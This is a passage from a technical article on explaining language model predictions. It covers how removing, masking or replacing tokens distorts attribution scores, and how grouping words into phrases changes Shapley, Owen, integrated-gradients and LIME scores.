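| Llama 3.1 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama lost about twice as much in the multilingual tests. The tasks and sampling also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap, but Ghosh and Jyothi found English comparatively stable. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left out nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, because Qwen already tokenizes them almost character by character.

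These experiments changed how the whole prompt was split, whereas dropping one token affects only the tokens around it. Both groups found that performance generally falls as the pieces get smaller, so the damage from one dropped token is probably slight. But they measured whether the model still did the task, and an attribution score can depend on a small change in log probability. A model could still give the right answer every time while its log probabilities changed enough to reorder the scores.

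Deleting a character can change how a model tokenizes the rest of the text, which can greatly affect its accuracy on some tasks. Llama 3.1 groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, its accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Deleting the first digit and tokenizing from the left again gives 492, 079 and 913, so every token changes. A score for the digit "8" would therefore include the effect of regrouping the other digits.

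Base models, which are not trained to follow requests, perform much worse. With prompts split into characters, they wrote misspelled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model understand the prompt but treat it as misspelled, and that base models imitate the misspellings. Dropping a token from a base model's prompt could therefore lower the probability of a correctly spelled answer even if the token was irrelevant to it.

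Ghosh and Jyothi reduced the problem by fine-tuning models on varied tokenizations, and fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages. An analyst explaining an existing model can't use this remedy. They could instead split the original text differently, without removing anything, and measure how much the target changes. Token scores smaller than that change would deserve little trust.

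### Confident answers to nonsense

Early research on broken grammar used models much smaller than today's. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's prediction and stops when any further removal would change it. One might expect the most important words to remain.

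In one of their examples, a passage says that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The questions in the question-answering dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 32 out of 100 on the reduced questions, down from 81 on the full ones. When they were asked to choose between a reduced question and one cut at random to the same length, they chose the reduced one only 54 per cent of the time.

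Another passage names the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Broncos and the Panthers. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changed, so leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a low score. Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the model, not of the attribution method, because the score shows that the model barely relied on the team's name.

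That may be right, but the model might instead use the name when it is there and guess the same answer when it is missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would distinguish the two explanations, because the right answer would then be a different place. A model that still gave the Broncos' practice ground would be ignoring the name.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, found similar behaviour in RoBERTa. They removed the half of the tokens that mattered least to each prediction. One negative film review became "a–n won do to franchise", and RoBERTa still classified it as negative with 99.96 per cent confidence. People judged 86 per cent of such texts meaningless, compared with 8 per cent of unaltered ones. RoBERTa kept its original label for 69 to 83 per cent of them, depending on the dataset. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since the procedure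 kept the tokens that mattered most, but the model should be less confident when the text is meaningless.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about reduced texts. The question-answering model then needed 5.0 words on average, up from 2.3, to keep its answer, and its accuracy on normal questions did not fall. So the models had been overconfident partly because their original training did not include reduced texts.

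### Averaging over likely replacements

Strange text can also make a model less confident, which inflates the scores of unimportant units. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." The model's probability that the sentence is positive fell from 0.979 to 0.890 when they replaced the second comma with a padding token. This drop makes the comma seem important, although it carries almost no information about the film.

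Their remedy, input marginalization, replaces the missing token with words that could plausibly stand in its place:

1. Put a mask token in place of the token to be scored.
2. Ask BERT how likely each word in its vocabulary is at that position.
3. Run the classifier with each word that has a probability above 0.00001.
4. Average the results, giving likelier words more weight.

In symbols, the probability of class *y* without token *i* is

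$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

where *x*<sub>−i</sub> is the text around the gap and *w* is a candidate word. The token's score is the difference in log-odds between the original probability and this average. On film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how fast the prediction changed. Input marginalization did best, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, showed that the test favoured it, because the test also used BERT to replace words. They repeated it on film reviews and added a version that deletes words. Lower numbers are better:

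| Scoring method | Test that deletes words | Test that uses BERT's replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Leave-one-out with deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Each method scored best on the test that altered the text the same way the method does. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results depend on how a test removes tokens, and advises comparing methods under identical perturbations. This makes a comparison consistent, but it can still favor the method whose perturbations most resemble the test's.

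Pham and colleagues therefore deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the words from every review, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy would suggest that the deleted words were more informative. Accuracy was 74.6 per cent with leave-one-out, 76.2 per cent with input marginalization and 89.2 per cent when they deleted random words. When they removed more words, the two methods did not differ significantly, and they found no evidence that marginalization was better.

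They trace part of its weakness to words that BERT can guess. When "hot" is missing from the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always "hot" itself. Suppose a classifier's probability is 0.95 with "hot" and would fall to 0.10 with any other word. Its average probability across replacements is 0.9997 × 0.95 + 0.0003 × 0.10, or about 0.9497, so "hot" gets a score near zero although the prediction depends on it. In the three datasets they used, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time.

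A score near zero is sensible as a measure of how much the word adds to what the rest of the text already implies, but it is wrong as a measure of whether the model used the word, which is what most people who use attribution want to know. Larger units reduce this problem because the whole phrase "hot air balloons" would be harder for BERT to predict than its first word. Pham and colleagues suggest that marginalization may also work better on phrases because deleting several neighbouring words affects the classifier more.

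Fluent replacements add new concepts as well as removing old ones, and *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021) objects that the new concepts can themselves change the prediction. In Kim and colleagues' example, one of BERT's candidates to replace the comma was "not", and the resulting "It's also, clearly not great fun" lowered the probability of a positive review to 0.457. BERT gave "not" a very low probability there, so it barely affected the average, but a method that tries only one replacement has no average to limit the effect of such a word.

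### What a drop shows about one trained model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when replacing part of an input changes a trained model's prediction, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change. Earlier researchers had argued that if a model does worse on an altered input, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that a model familiar with the altered input would have had different training data, so it would be a different model.

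The reply is correct, but analysts usually want to know more than it establishes. Replacing a comma with padding both removes the comma and inserts the padding. The replacement caused the drop, but the padding may be responsible, so the drop does not show that the comma mattered.

Hase and colleagues make another argument, which they consider stronger. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies its design gives it before training. They call scores based on these outputs "socially misaligned", meaning that the scores convey a different kind of information than people expect.

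Their example is a BERT classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the analyst replaces it with a mask token, and so compares every word with the same lone mask. No training example was a lone mask, so the classifier could not have learned a label for it.

Suppose two copies of this classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. "Great" then scores 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, even if both copies give the same output for every real word. Each score is correct for its own copy, but the difference between them comes from the mask and not from what either copy learned about "great".

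This argument applies to any unit, because the replacement for a sentence can be as unfamiliar as one for a token. The argument matters less when the altered text resembles ordinary writing, since the model's training then has more influence on its response.

### Five replacement rules

Hase and colleagues then compared replacement rules. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens with each rule and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the removed tokens were the same for every rule, the researchers took a larger fall to mean that the altered texts were less like the model's training data.

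| Rule | Treatment of an absent token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Stop the model from attending to it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | Put the mask token in its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | Take it out and close the gap | Up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on reviews |
| Zero vector | Set its embedding to zeros | Up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on reviews |
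| Marginalization | Average over likely replacements | Regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule |

Marginalization's low accuracy is surprising, because it is the only rule that fills the gaps with real words. The drop may come from new evidence in the replacements rather than from unfamiliar text, in which case accuracy is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the text is. If the method replaces "great" with "terrible", a good classifier should change its label, but this experiment would count the change as an error.

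Hase and colleagues mainly recommend changing the model. In counterfactual training, each batch also contains a copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement rules. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

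By their own reply about trained models, however, the result is a different model, so its scores explain its own predictions rather than those of the model someone wanted to explain. The method suits developers who can train the classifier they will use, but it does not help an analyst with a finished language model. Its training copies also need labels, which open-ended answers do not have.

### Deletion and masking in language models

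BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so masked text is fairly similar to what they were trained on. Most current language models learned to predict the next token instead. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared replacement rules on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and on a version they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

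They first measured how surprising 200 original reviews were to each version, using the negative log probability of the text. They called an altered review out-of-distribution if it was more surprising than 99 per cent of the originals. They altered between 10 and 50 per cent of the tokens, choosing those that an attribution method ranked highest. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

| Replacement rule | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-tuned version |
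|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Fluent replacement by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

For the instruction-tuned version, the ranking in this table is nearly the reverse of Hase and colleagues' ranking. The mask token, one of the best rules for BERT, is the worst in this table. Their advice on masks may therefore not apply to the models people now use most.

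The two experiments measured different things, though. A model that predicts the next token is bound to give a mask in the middle of a review a low probability, but it may still judge the rest of the review well. The low figures for the fine-tuned version may also be misleading. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, so that version may fail to detect how unusual the text is.

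They did find a practical effect when they ranked attribution methods by how few tokens had to change to flip the instruction-tuned version's prediction. The rankings agreed closely across three models that wrote fluent replacements, but agreement was low with masks, deletion and the attention mask. However, the models that wrote the fluent replacements had instructions to push the review towards another label, so those replacements are not a neutral baseline.

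Researchers still disagree about masks. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token at the embedding level and asserts that this adds no out-of-distribution artefacts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's figures are a reason to test that claim separately for each model. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses underscores as a mask and points out that they show the model that something is hidden. A model may react to a visibly censored prompt, for example by asking for the missing words, and that reaction would affect the score.

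Deletion gives no such hint, but Amara and colleagues report that it often disrupts the grammar and makes a model's answers erratic, which is why ConceptX can also use neutral replacements. *Noiser* (2025) instead adds a limited amount of noise to the input. This keeps the input close to the original, but it is a different test from removing a word.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the altered text as it is and correct the model's output. They study missingness bias, a tendency to favour certain answers merely because parts of the input are missing. They measure it as

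$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_{\text{altered}} \,\|\, q_{\text{original}}\bigr) = \sum_{k} q_{\text{altered}}(k)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{altered}}(k)}{q_{\text{original}}(k)}$$

where *q*(*k*) is the share of inputs for which the model chooses answer *k*. Suppose a model chooses each of four answers equally often on complete questions. With half the words missing, it chooses A 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent of the time. The bias is then about 0.20. If the model made more mistakes but still chose all four answers equally often, the bias would be zero. The measure thus separates a skew towards one answer from an ordinary loss of information, which accuracy alone cannot do.

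Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and replaces *z*, the list of the model's raw scores for the answers, with *Wz* + *b*. It learns the numbers in *W* and *b* from pairs of complete and altered inputs, so that the corrected answer to the altered input matches the model's answer to the complete one.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3.1 8B with medical multiple-choice questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". It reduced the bias, and separate corrections for different shares of missing words worked better than a single one. Deleting the words instead of replacing them gave inconsistent results. Since such a simple correction works, they conclude that the bias is often superficial.

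It is less clear that MCal's correction improves explanations of text, because the tests of explanation quality used brain scans. The training goal is also questionable. MCal learns to restore the model's original answer even when the missing words contained the decisive symptom and the model should become unsure. MCal also needs a fixed list of answers, so it does not apply directly to a paragraph that a model writes freely.

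### How much text is missing

Larger units prevent most broken tokenization and much broken grammar, but they don't reduce the amount of text that a method removes. The Shapley formula shows why. When it scores one of *d* units, there are C(*d* − 1, *s*) sets of *s* companions, and each has the weight *s*!(*d* − *s* − 1)!/*d*!. Multiplying the two gives the total weight for sets of that size:

$$\binom{d-1}{s}\,\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!} = \frac{1}{d}$$

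The result doesn't depend on *s*, so every size from 0 to *d* − 1 has equal weight. On average, half of the other units are missing, whether the text is split into 500 tokens or 20 sentences. In about a fifth of cases, at least 80 per cent are missing. LIME's default sampling also removes about half of the distinct words on average.

Larger units leave fewer gaps and change where they fall. If a method deletes each unit with probability one half, a 500-token text has about 125 separate gaps when the units are tokens. The same text divided into 20 sentences has about five, all at sentence boundaries. With words as units, deleting half of the Palm Coast prompt might leave "lives Palm and a lawyer. personal include". Deleting half of a 20-sentence article leaves ten readable sentences, although some may depend on the deleted ones.

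Removing fewer units at once addresses the problem more directly. Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy their BERT classifiers lost:

| Task | One token deleted | About half the tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Sentence pairs | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
| Questions about a passage | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

Some of the loss in the last column is to be expected, because half of the evidence is gone. But the figures suggest that leave-one-out rarely creates texts that these classifiers cannot handle, even with the smallest units. Sridhar and colleagues likewise report that missingness bias is strongly related to how much of the input is missing.

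Fluent replacements may therefore be more useful when a method removes many units. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's texts with BERT's best guesses, the attribution scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrained the classifier, but they did not agree better with the words people had highlighted.

An analyst can also limit how many units are removed together, as MExGen does, but may then miss facts that can substitute for each other, such as Dave's city and job.

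The amount of text removed can also distort comparisons between attribution methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher average scores keeps more tokens, so it can do well even if it ranks tokens badly. The paper corrects for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. These tests are meant to be gentler than removing every token that scores below a cut-off, but they still set the embeddings of dropped tokens to zero, which did poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

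### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies varies the unit while keeping the amount of removed text constant, so they cannot show whether removing sentences distorts a model's judgement less than removing the same number of words in scattered pieces.

A direct test could use passages that contain one invented fact, such as the code to Dave's locker, among unrelated sentences. Researchers would remove only unrelated text, then ask an instruction-tuned model for the code, which it could not know from training. Any change in the code's log probability would then come from altering the passage rather than from losing evidence. Shorter passages written normally around the same fact would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

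The researchers would remove 10, 50 and 80 per cent of the unrelated words, in units of tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. They would test each combination with deletion, masks and neutral replacements. If broken tokenization and grammar are the main problem, removing scattered tokens should distort the answer much more than removing whole sentences. If the amount of missing text is the main problem, the unit should make little difference. Removing the code itself would test for the opposite error, in which the model stays confident without any evidence.

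To complete Hase and colleagues' argument about seeds, researchers could fine-tune several copies of the model with different seeds and compare how much the copies disagree about complete and altered passages. If they disagree much more about the altered ones, the scores depend partly on chance. Repeating the comparison for each type of unit would show whether larger units reduce that dependence.

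## How grouping changes what a score means

Even when the model can judge every altered text, a phrase's score may not equal the sum of its words' scores. Take a film review that contains "not bad", and keep the rest of the review fixed. Suppose the model's output is 0 with neither word, −0.2 with only "not", −0.8 with only "bad" and +0.5 with both, where positive numbers mean praise. These invented values give several different scores:

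| Score | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "bad": −0.8 | −0.8 − 0 | Adding "bad" when "not" is absent |
| "bad": +0.7 | 0.5 − (−0.2) | Adding "bad" when "not" is present (leave-one-out) |
| "bad": −0.05 | Average of −0.8 and +0.7 | Adding "bad", averaged over both orders (Shapley value) |
| "not": +0.55 | Average of −0.2 and +1.3 | Adding "not", averaged over both orders (Shapley value) |
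| "not bad": +0.5 | 0.5 − 0 | Adding the whole phrase |

The word "bad" has a large effect in both cases, but the effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel when averaged. A reader who sees only the average of −0.05 might conclude that the model ignores the word. The phrase's score of +0.5 shows that the two words together are praise.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to score a larger unit such as a sentence. The indirect method adds up the scores of the sentence's tokens. The direct method removes and restores whole sentences to score each one. They justify the indirect method on the grounds that Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the model's output, and by assuming that the features are independent. But a correct total for the whole text does not guarantee that the sum for each sentence matches its direct score. The two methods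 agree in the "not bad" example, since 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, but they can disagree when there is a third word.

### Why leave-one-out scores don't add up

With leave-one-out, two words are enough to produce a disagreement:

| How the output depends on the two words | Score of each word | Sum | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough for an output of 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The output is 1 only with both words | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
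| "not bad" | 1.3 and 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The difference is exactly the interaction between the two words, the quantity that HEDGE uses to decide where to divide a text:

$$\phi^{\text{LOO}}_{\{i,j\}} = \phi^{\text{LOO}}_i + \phi^{\text{LOO}}_j - \bigl[v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}) - v(D \setminus \{j\}) + v(D \setminus \{i,j\})\bigr]$$

The bracket equals −1, 1 and 1.5 in the three rows. To get a leave-one-out score for a phrase, an analyst should therefore remove the whole phrase at once, which takes only one more run of the model. Comparing the result with the sum also shows how strongly the words interact.

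An advantage of leave-one-out over Shapley values is that the score of "FL" stays the same however the analyst groups the other words. The score compares only the full prompt with the prompt without "FL".

### Writing the output as a sum of interactions

To see when direct and indirect Shapley scores differ, we can write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of units. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, define them step by step, starting with the smallest sets:

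$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{B \subsetneq T} m(B)$$

The term *m*(*T*) is the part of the output that appears only when every unit in *T* is present, after subtracting the contributions of smaller sets. For "not bad", the terms are −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and +1.5 for the two together, which add up to the output of 0.5.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

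"Not" therefore gets −0.2 + 0.75 = 0.55, and "bad" gets −0.8 + 0.75 = −0.05. Leave-one-out instead gives each unit the full value of every term it belongs to, so adding the scores of "not" and "bad" counts their joint term twice and makes the sum 1.5 too high.

Suppose the analyst merges some units into a group and leaves the others separate. Game theorists call the result a merged game or quotient game, because the group counts as a single player. Consider a term that involves *a* members of the group and *b* units outside it. In the merged game, the group and the *b* outside units share the term equally, so the group gets 1/(*b* + 1) of it. If the units stay separate, the *a* members together get *a*/(*a* + *b*).

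| Members inside the group (*a*) | Units outside (*b*) | Direct share | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Subtracting the direct share from the indirect one gives

$$\frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{1}{b+1} = \frac{b\,(a-1)}{(a+b)(b+1)}$$

The difference is zero if *b* is 0 or *a* is 1, so a term causes a difference only if it connects at least two units inside the group to at least one outside. A pairwise interaction involves only two units, so it never causes a difference, however strong.

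Language can easily produce larger interactions. In "'Not bad', said nobody", the last two words reverse a judgement that exists only when "not" and "bad" are both present. A model that reads the sentence correctly probably has a term connecting all four words, in which case the direct score of "not bad" could differ from the indirect one.

*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) uses the merged game to define the value of a single group when all other units stay separate. If the output needs all *n* units, a group of *c* units has a direct score of 1/(*n* − *c* + 1), while its indirect score, the sum of its members' separate values, is *c*/*n*. For example, if a model needs all 20 words of a prompt, a ten-word sentence has an indirect score of 1/2 but a direct score of 1/11. If the analyst also merges the other ten words into a sentence, the first sentence's direct score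 rises to 1/2. A group's direct score therefore depends on how the analyst divides the rest of the prompt.

### Three words from the Palm Coast prompt

Suppose a model's output is 1 if "Palm", "Coast" and "FL" are all present, and 0 otherwise. The three words share the only term equally, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst merges "Palm" and "Coast", the town and the state get 1/2 each. The town's direct score is then lower than its indirect score of 2/3. The score of "FL" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the model and the prompt are the same and "FL" was not merged.

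Merging can also have the opposite effect. The table compares three models, all of which give each word a Shapley value of 1/3 when the words are separate. The last two columns show the interaction between "Palm" and "Coast":

| Words the model needs for an output of 1 | "Palm Coast", indirect | "Palm Coast", direct | "FL" after merging | Interaction without "FL" | Interaction with "FL" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
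| All three | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Any one | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |

If any two words are enough, the town's name can produce the output without the state. When the name is treated as a single unit, "FL" therefore never changes the output and scores 0. Scoring each word separately gives the same scores for all three models, but merging the town's words distinguishes this model from the other two.

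The last two columns show why merging raises or lowers the score. Flores and colleagues report a 2003 result by Segal, which implies that merging two units lowers their total score if the other units increase the interaction between them, and raises it if the other units reduce it. "FL" increases the interaction between "Palm" and "Coast" from 0 to 1 in the first row and from −1 to 0 in the last, so merging lowers the town's score in both rows. Knowing whether "Palm" and "Coast" support or duplicate each other is therefore not enough to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

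Individual scores can also be a poor guide to which group matters most. Flores and colleagues give the example of a network with two hubs, each with three contacts of its own, and an intermediary who connects the hubs. A set of at least two people is worth 1 if they can all reach one another through members of the set, and 0 otherwise. The hubs have the highest individual values, at 0.39 each, and the intermediary has 0.36. But the two hubs as a group are worth 0.50, while one hub and the intermediary are worth 0.67, because the hubs can't reach each other without the intermediary. Similarly, the two highest-scoring words in a prompt may not form its highest-scoring pair.

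### Dividing a phrase's score among its words

An analyst may want one score for "Palm Coast" and also separate scores for "Palm" and "Coast" that add up to it. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, provides all three. It works like the Shapley value but, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, counts only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively.

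The three words have six possible orders. Two of them put "FL" between "Palm" and "Coast", so the Owen value leaves these out. In the model that needs all three words, the last word to arrive gets the credit:

| Order | Word that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Palm, Coast, FL | FL |
| Coast, Palm, FL | FL |
| FL, Palm, Coast | Coast |
| FL, Coast, Palm | Palm |

"FL" gets 1/2, and "Palm" and "Coast" get 1/4 each. The town's total is 1/2, the same as its direct score. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation as dividing the output among the groups, then dividing each group's share among its members. The shares within a group always add up to its score in the merged game. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) uses this property to break a difference between two populations into parts.

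This lets a reader break a phrase's score into word scores that add up to the same total. But the word scores now depend on the grouping. The model's output depends equally on the three words, yet "FL" gets twice as much as "Palm" only because "Palm" belongs to a group. If the analyst groups "Coast" with "FL" instead, "Palm" gets 1/2. Likewise, using a different tree in PartitionSHAP can change any token's score.

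### Arguments for direct scores

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, favour scoring a group directly over adding up the scores of its members. They work with tabular data, such as a driver's record and details of the car, and calculate one Shapley value for each group of columns. With 50 columns in five groups, this reduces the computation by a factor of more than 10<sup>13</sup>. They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it takes longer to compute and can differ from the group's Shapley value.

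They prove that the two methods agree under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.
- The features in different groups are statistically independent.

Together, these conditions rule out every term that crosses from one group to another, so *b* is always 0. Independence matters because their method averages over likely values of the absent features, given the ones that are present. If features in different groups are correlated, a present feature changes the likely values of absent features in other groups, which can create interactions even in an additive model. The same can happen with text when BERT predicts the missing words from the surrounding ones. With a fixed replacement, such as a mask token, the first condition is enough.

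The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since pairwise interactions between groups cause no gap either. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues added products of two features from different groups to a linear model. As expected, this did not increase the gap when the features were independent, but the gap grew with stronger correlations. In another simulation, they added curved functions of two features and found a large gap even without correlation. This conflicts with the derivation above, because a curved function of two independent features is still a pairwise interaction. Sampling error may be the cause, since they estimated the outputs from 1,000 random samples.

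Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give a different argument for direct scores, based on models that predict whether a borrower will default. A lender can record late payments as "less than three months late" and "more than three months late", or as "all late payments" and "more than three months late". Both versions contain the same information, but in their example the summed Shapley value for late payments is about 1/2 with the first and 2/3 with the second. The direct score is the same for both, because the method adds and removes all the information about late payments together.

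How a tokenizer splits a word is a similar choice about how to record the same information. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into two tokens and leaves "continent" whole, and the model needs all three tokens to give an answer. The indirect scores are then 2/3 for "Catalonia" and 1/3 for "continent". The direct word scores are 1/2 each, however the tokenizer splits the words.

In another example from Chen and colleagues, two kinds of late payment raise a borrower's predicted risk and a third feature lowers it. When the number of one kind of late payment rises from two to four, the summed Shapley value for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.16, even though the borrower has become riskier. The direct score stays at about 1.00. The late payments now outweigh the third feature in more combinations, which makes that feature's score less negative. The scores must still add up to nearly the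 same total, so the sum for late payments falls.

### Arguments for adding up separate scores

Research on data valuation has reached the opposite conclusion. It divides the credit for a trained model among the people who supplied its training data, for example to decide how much to pay them. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a "shell company attack". If each supplier counts as one unit, a supplier can increase their total credit by splitting the same data among several companies, which leaves less for the other suppliers.

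They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total if the average performance *U*(*s*) of a model trained on *s* data points satisfies

$$U(s+3) - 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) - U(s) > 0$$

This often holds when each additional data point helps less than the one before, and evidence in a prompt can work similarly. Suppose passage A has one sentence and passage B has two, and the target is 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875 when zero, one, two or three of these sentences are present. With the passages as units, A scores 0.313 and B scores 0.563. If the analyst splits B into its two sentences, their scores add up to 0.583 and A's score falls to 0.292. This small change comes entirely from the segmentation.

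Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's value must not depend on how the other data are grouped. They prove that only the sum of the members' individual Shapley values satisfies both this condition and versions of the usual Shapley axioms. They also give an algorithm that estimates the sum without first estimating each member's value, which weakens the objection that indirect scores take too long to compute. However, the algorithm's guarantee assumes that a single data point has little effect once there are many others. A single word such as "not" can reverse a model's answer, so the guarantee may not hold for text.

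Their solution also relies on data having a natural smallest unit, the data point. Text has several candidates, so the total for "Catalonia" depends on whether the analyst adds up token scores or scores the whole word as one unit. If the analyst adds up token scores, grouping the tokens later doesn't change the total, but the scores still depend on the tokenizer.

The axioms can't settle the disagreement. Flores and colleagues show that the direct and indirect scores satisfy the same axioms except for the score a group should get when the output needs every unit, which is 1/(*n* − *c* + 1) for the direct score and *c*/*n* for the indirect one. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the one essential property is that the scores add up to the output, but both methods satisfy it when the groups cover the whole text.

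An analyst who wants to know how a complete phrase affects the output should use the direct score, which is measured by adding and removing the whole phrase. The indirect score is better for comparing several groupings of the same text, because the scores of the smallest units stay the same in every grouping.

### Integrated gradients and linear surrogates

Integrated gradients avoid the disagreement because the method never adds or removes units one at a time. It moves all the token vectors from the baseline to their real values together. The score of a group *G* is

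$$\phi_G = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in G} (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of token *i* and *x′*<sub>i</sub> is its baseline. This is the sum of the tokens' scores, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Grouping doesn't change the path, so it can't change the scores of other tokens either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the Shapley value, by contrast, as an average over all the paths that switch the inputs one at a time. Merging "Palm" and "Coast" removes the paths that switch them separately, so the average can change.

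Suppose a model multiplies three numbers, one for each word in the Palm Coast example, and each rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Integrated gradients then give every word a score of ∫*t*² d*t* = 1/3, so "Palm Coast" scores 2/3 whether or not the analyst treats it as a group. The scores are consistent, but deleting the town would lower the output from 1 to 0, which is more than 2/3. Integrated gradients also fail the test with the risky borrower, because the summed score for late payments falls from 2.00 to 1.50 when there are more of them.

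Linear surrogates generally don't add up, because a straight-line fit can leave out part of an interaction. For LIME, the formula from Mardaoui and Garreau implies that in a long text with a large bandwidth, each of *p* words that the model needs together gets a score of about 6/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)]:

| Units the model needs together | LIME score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
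| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

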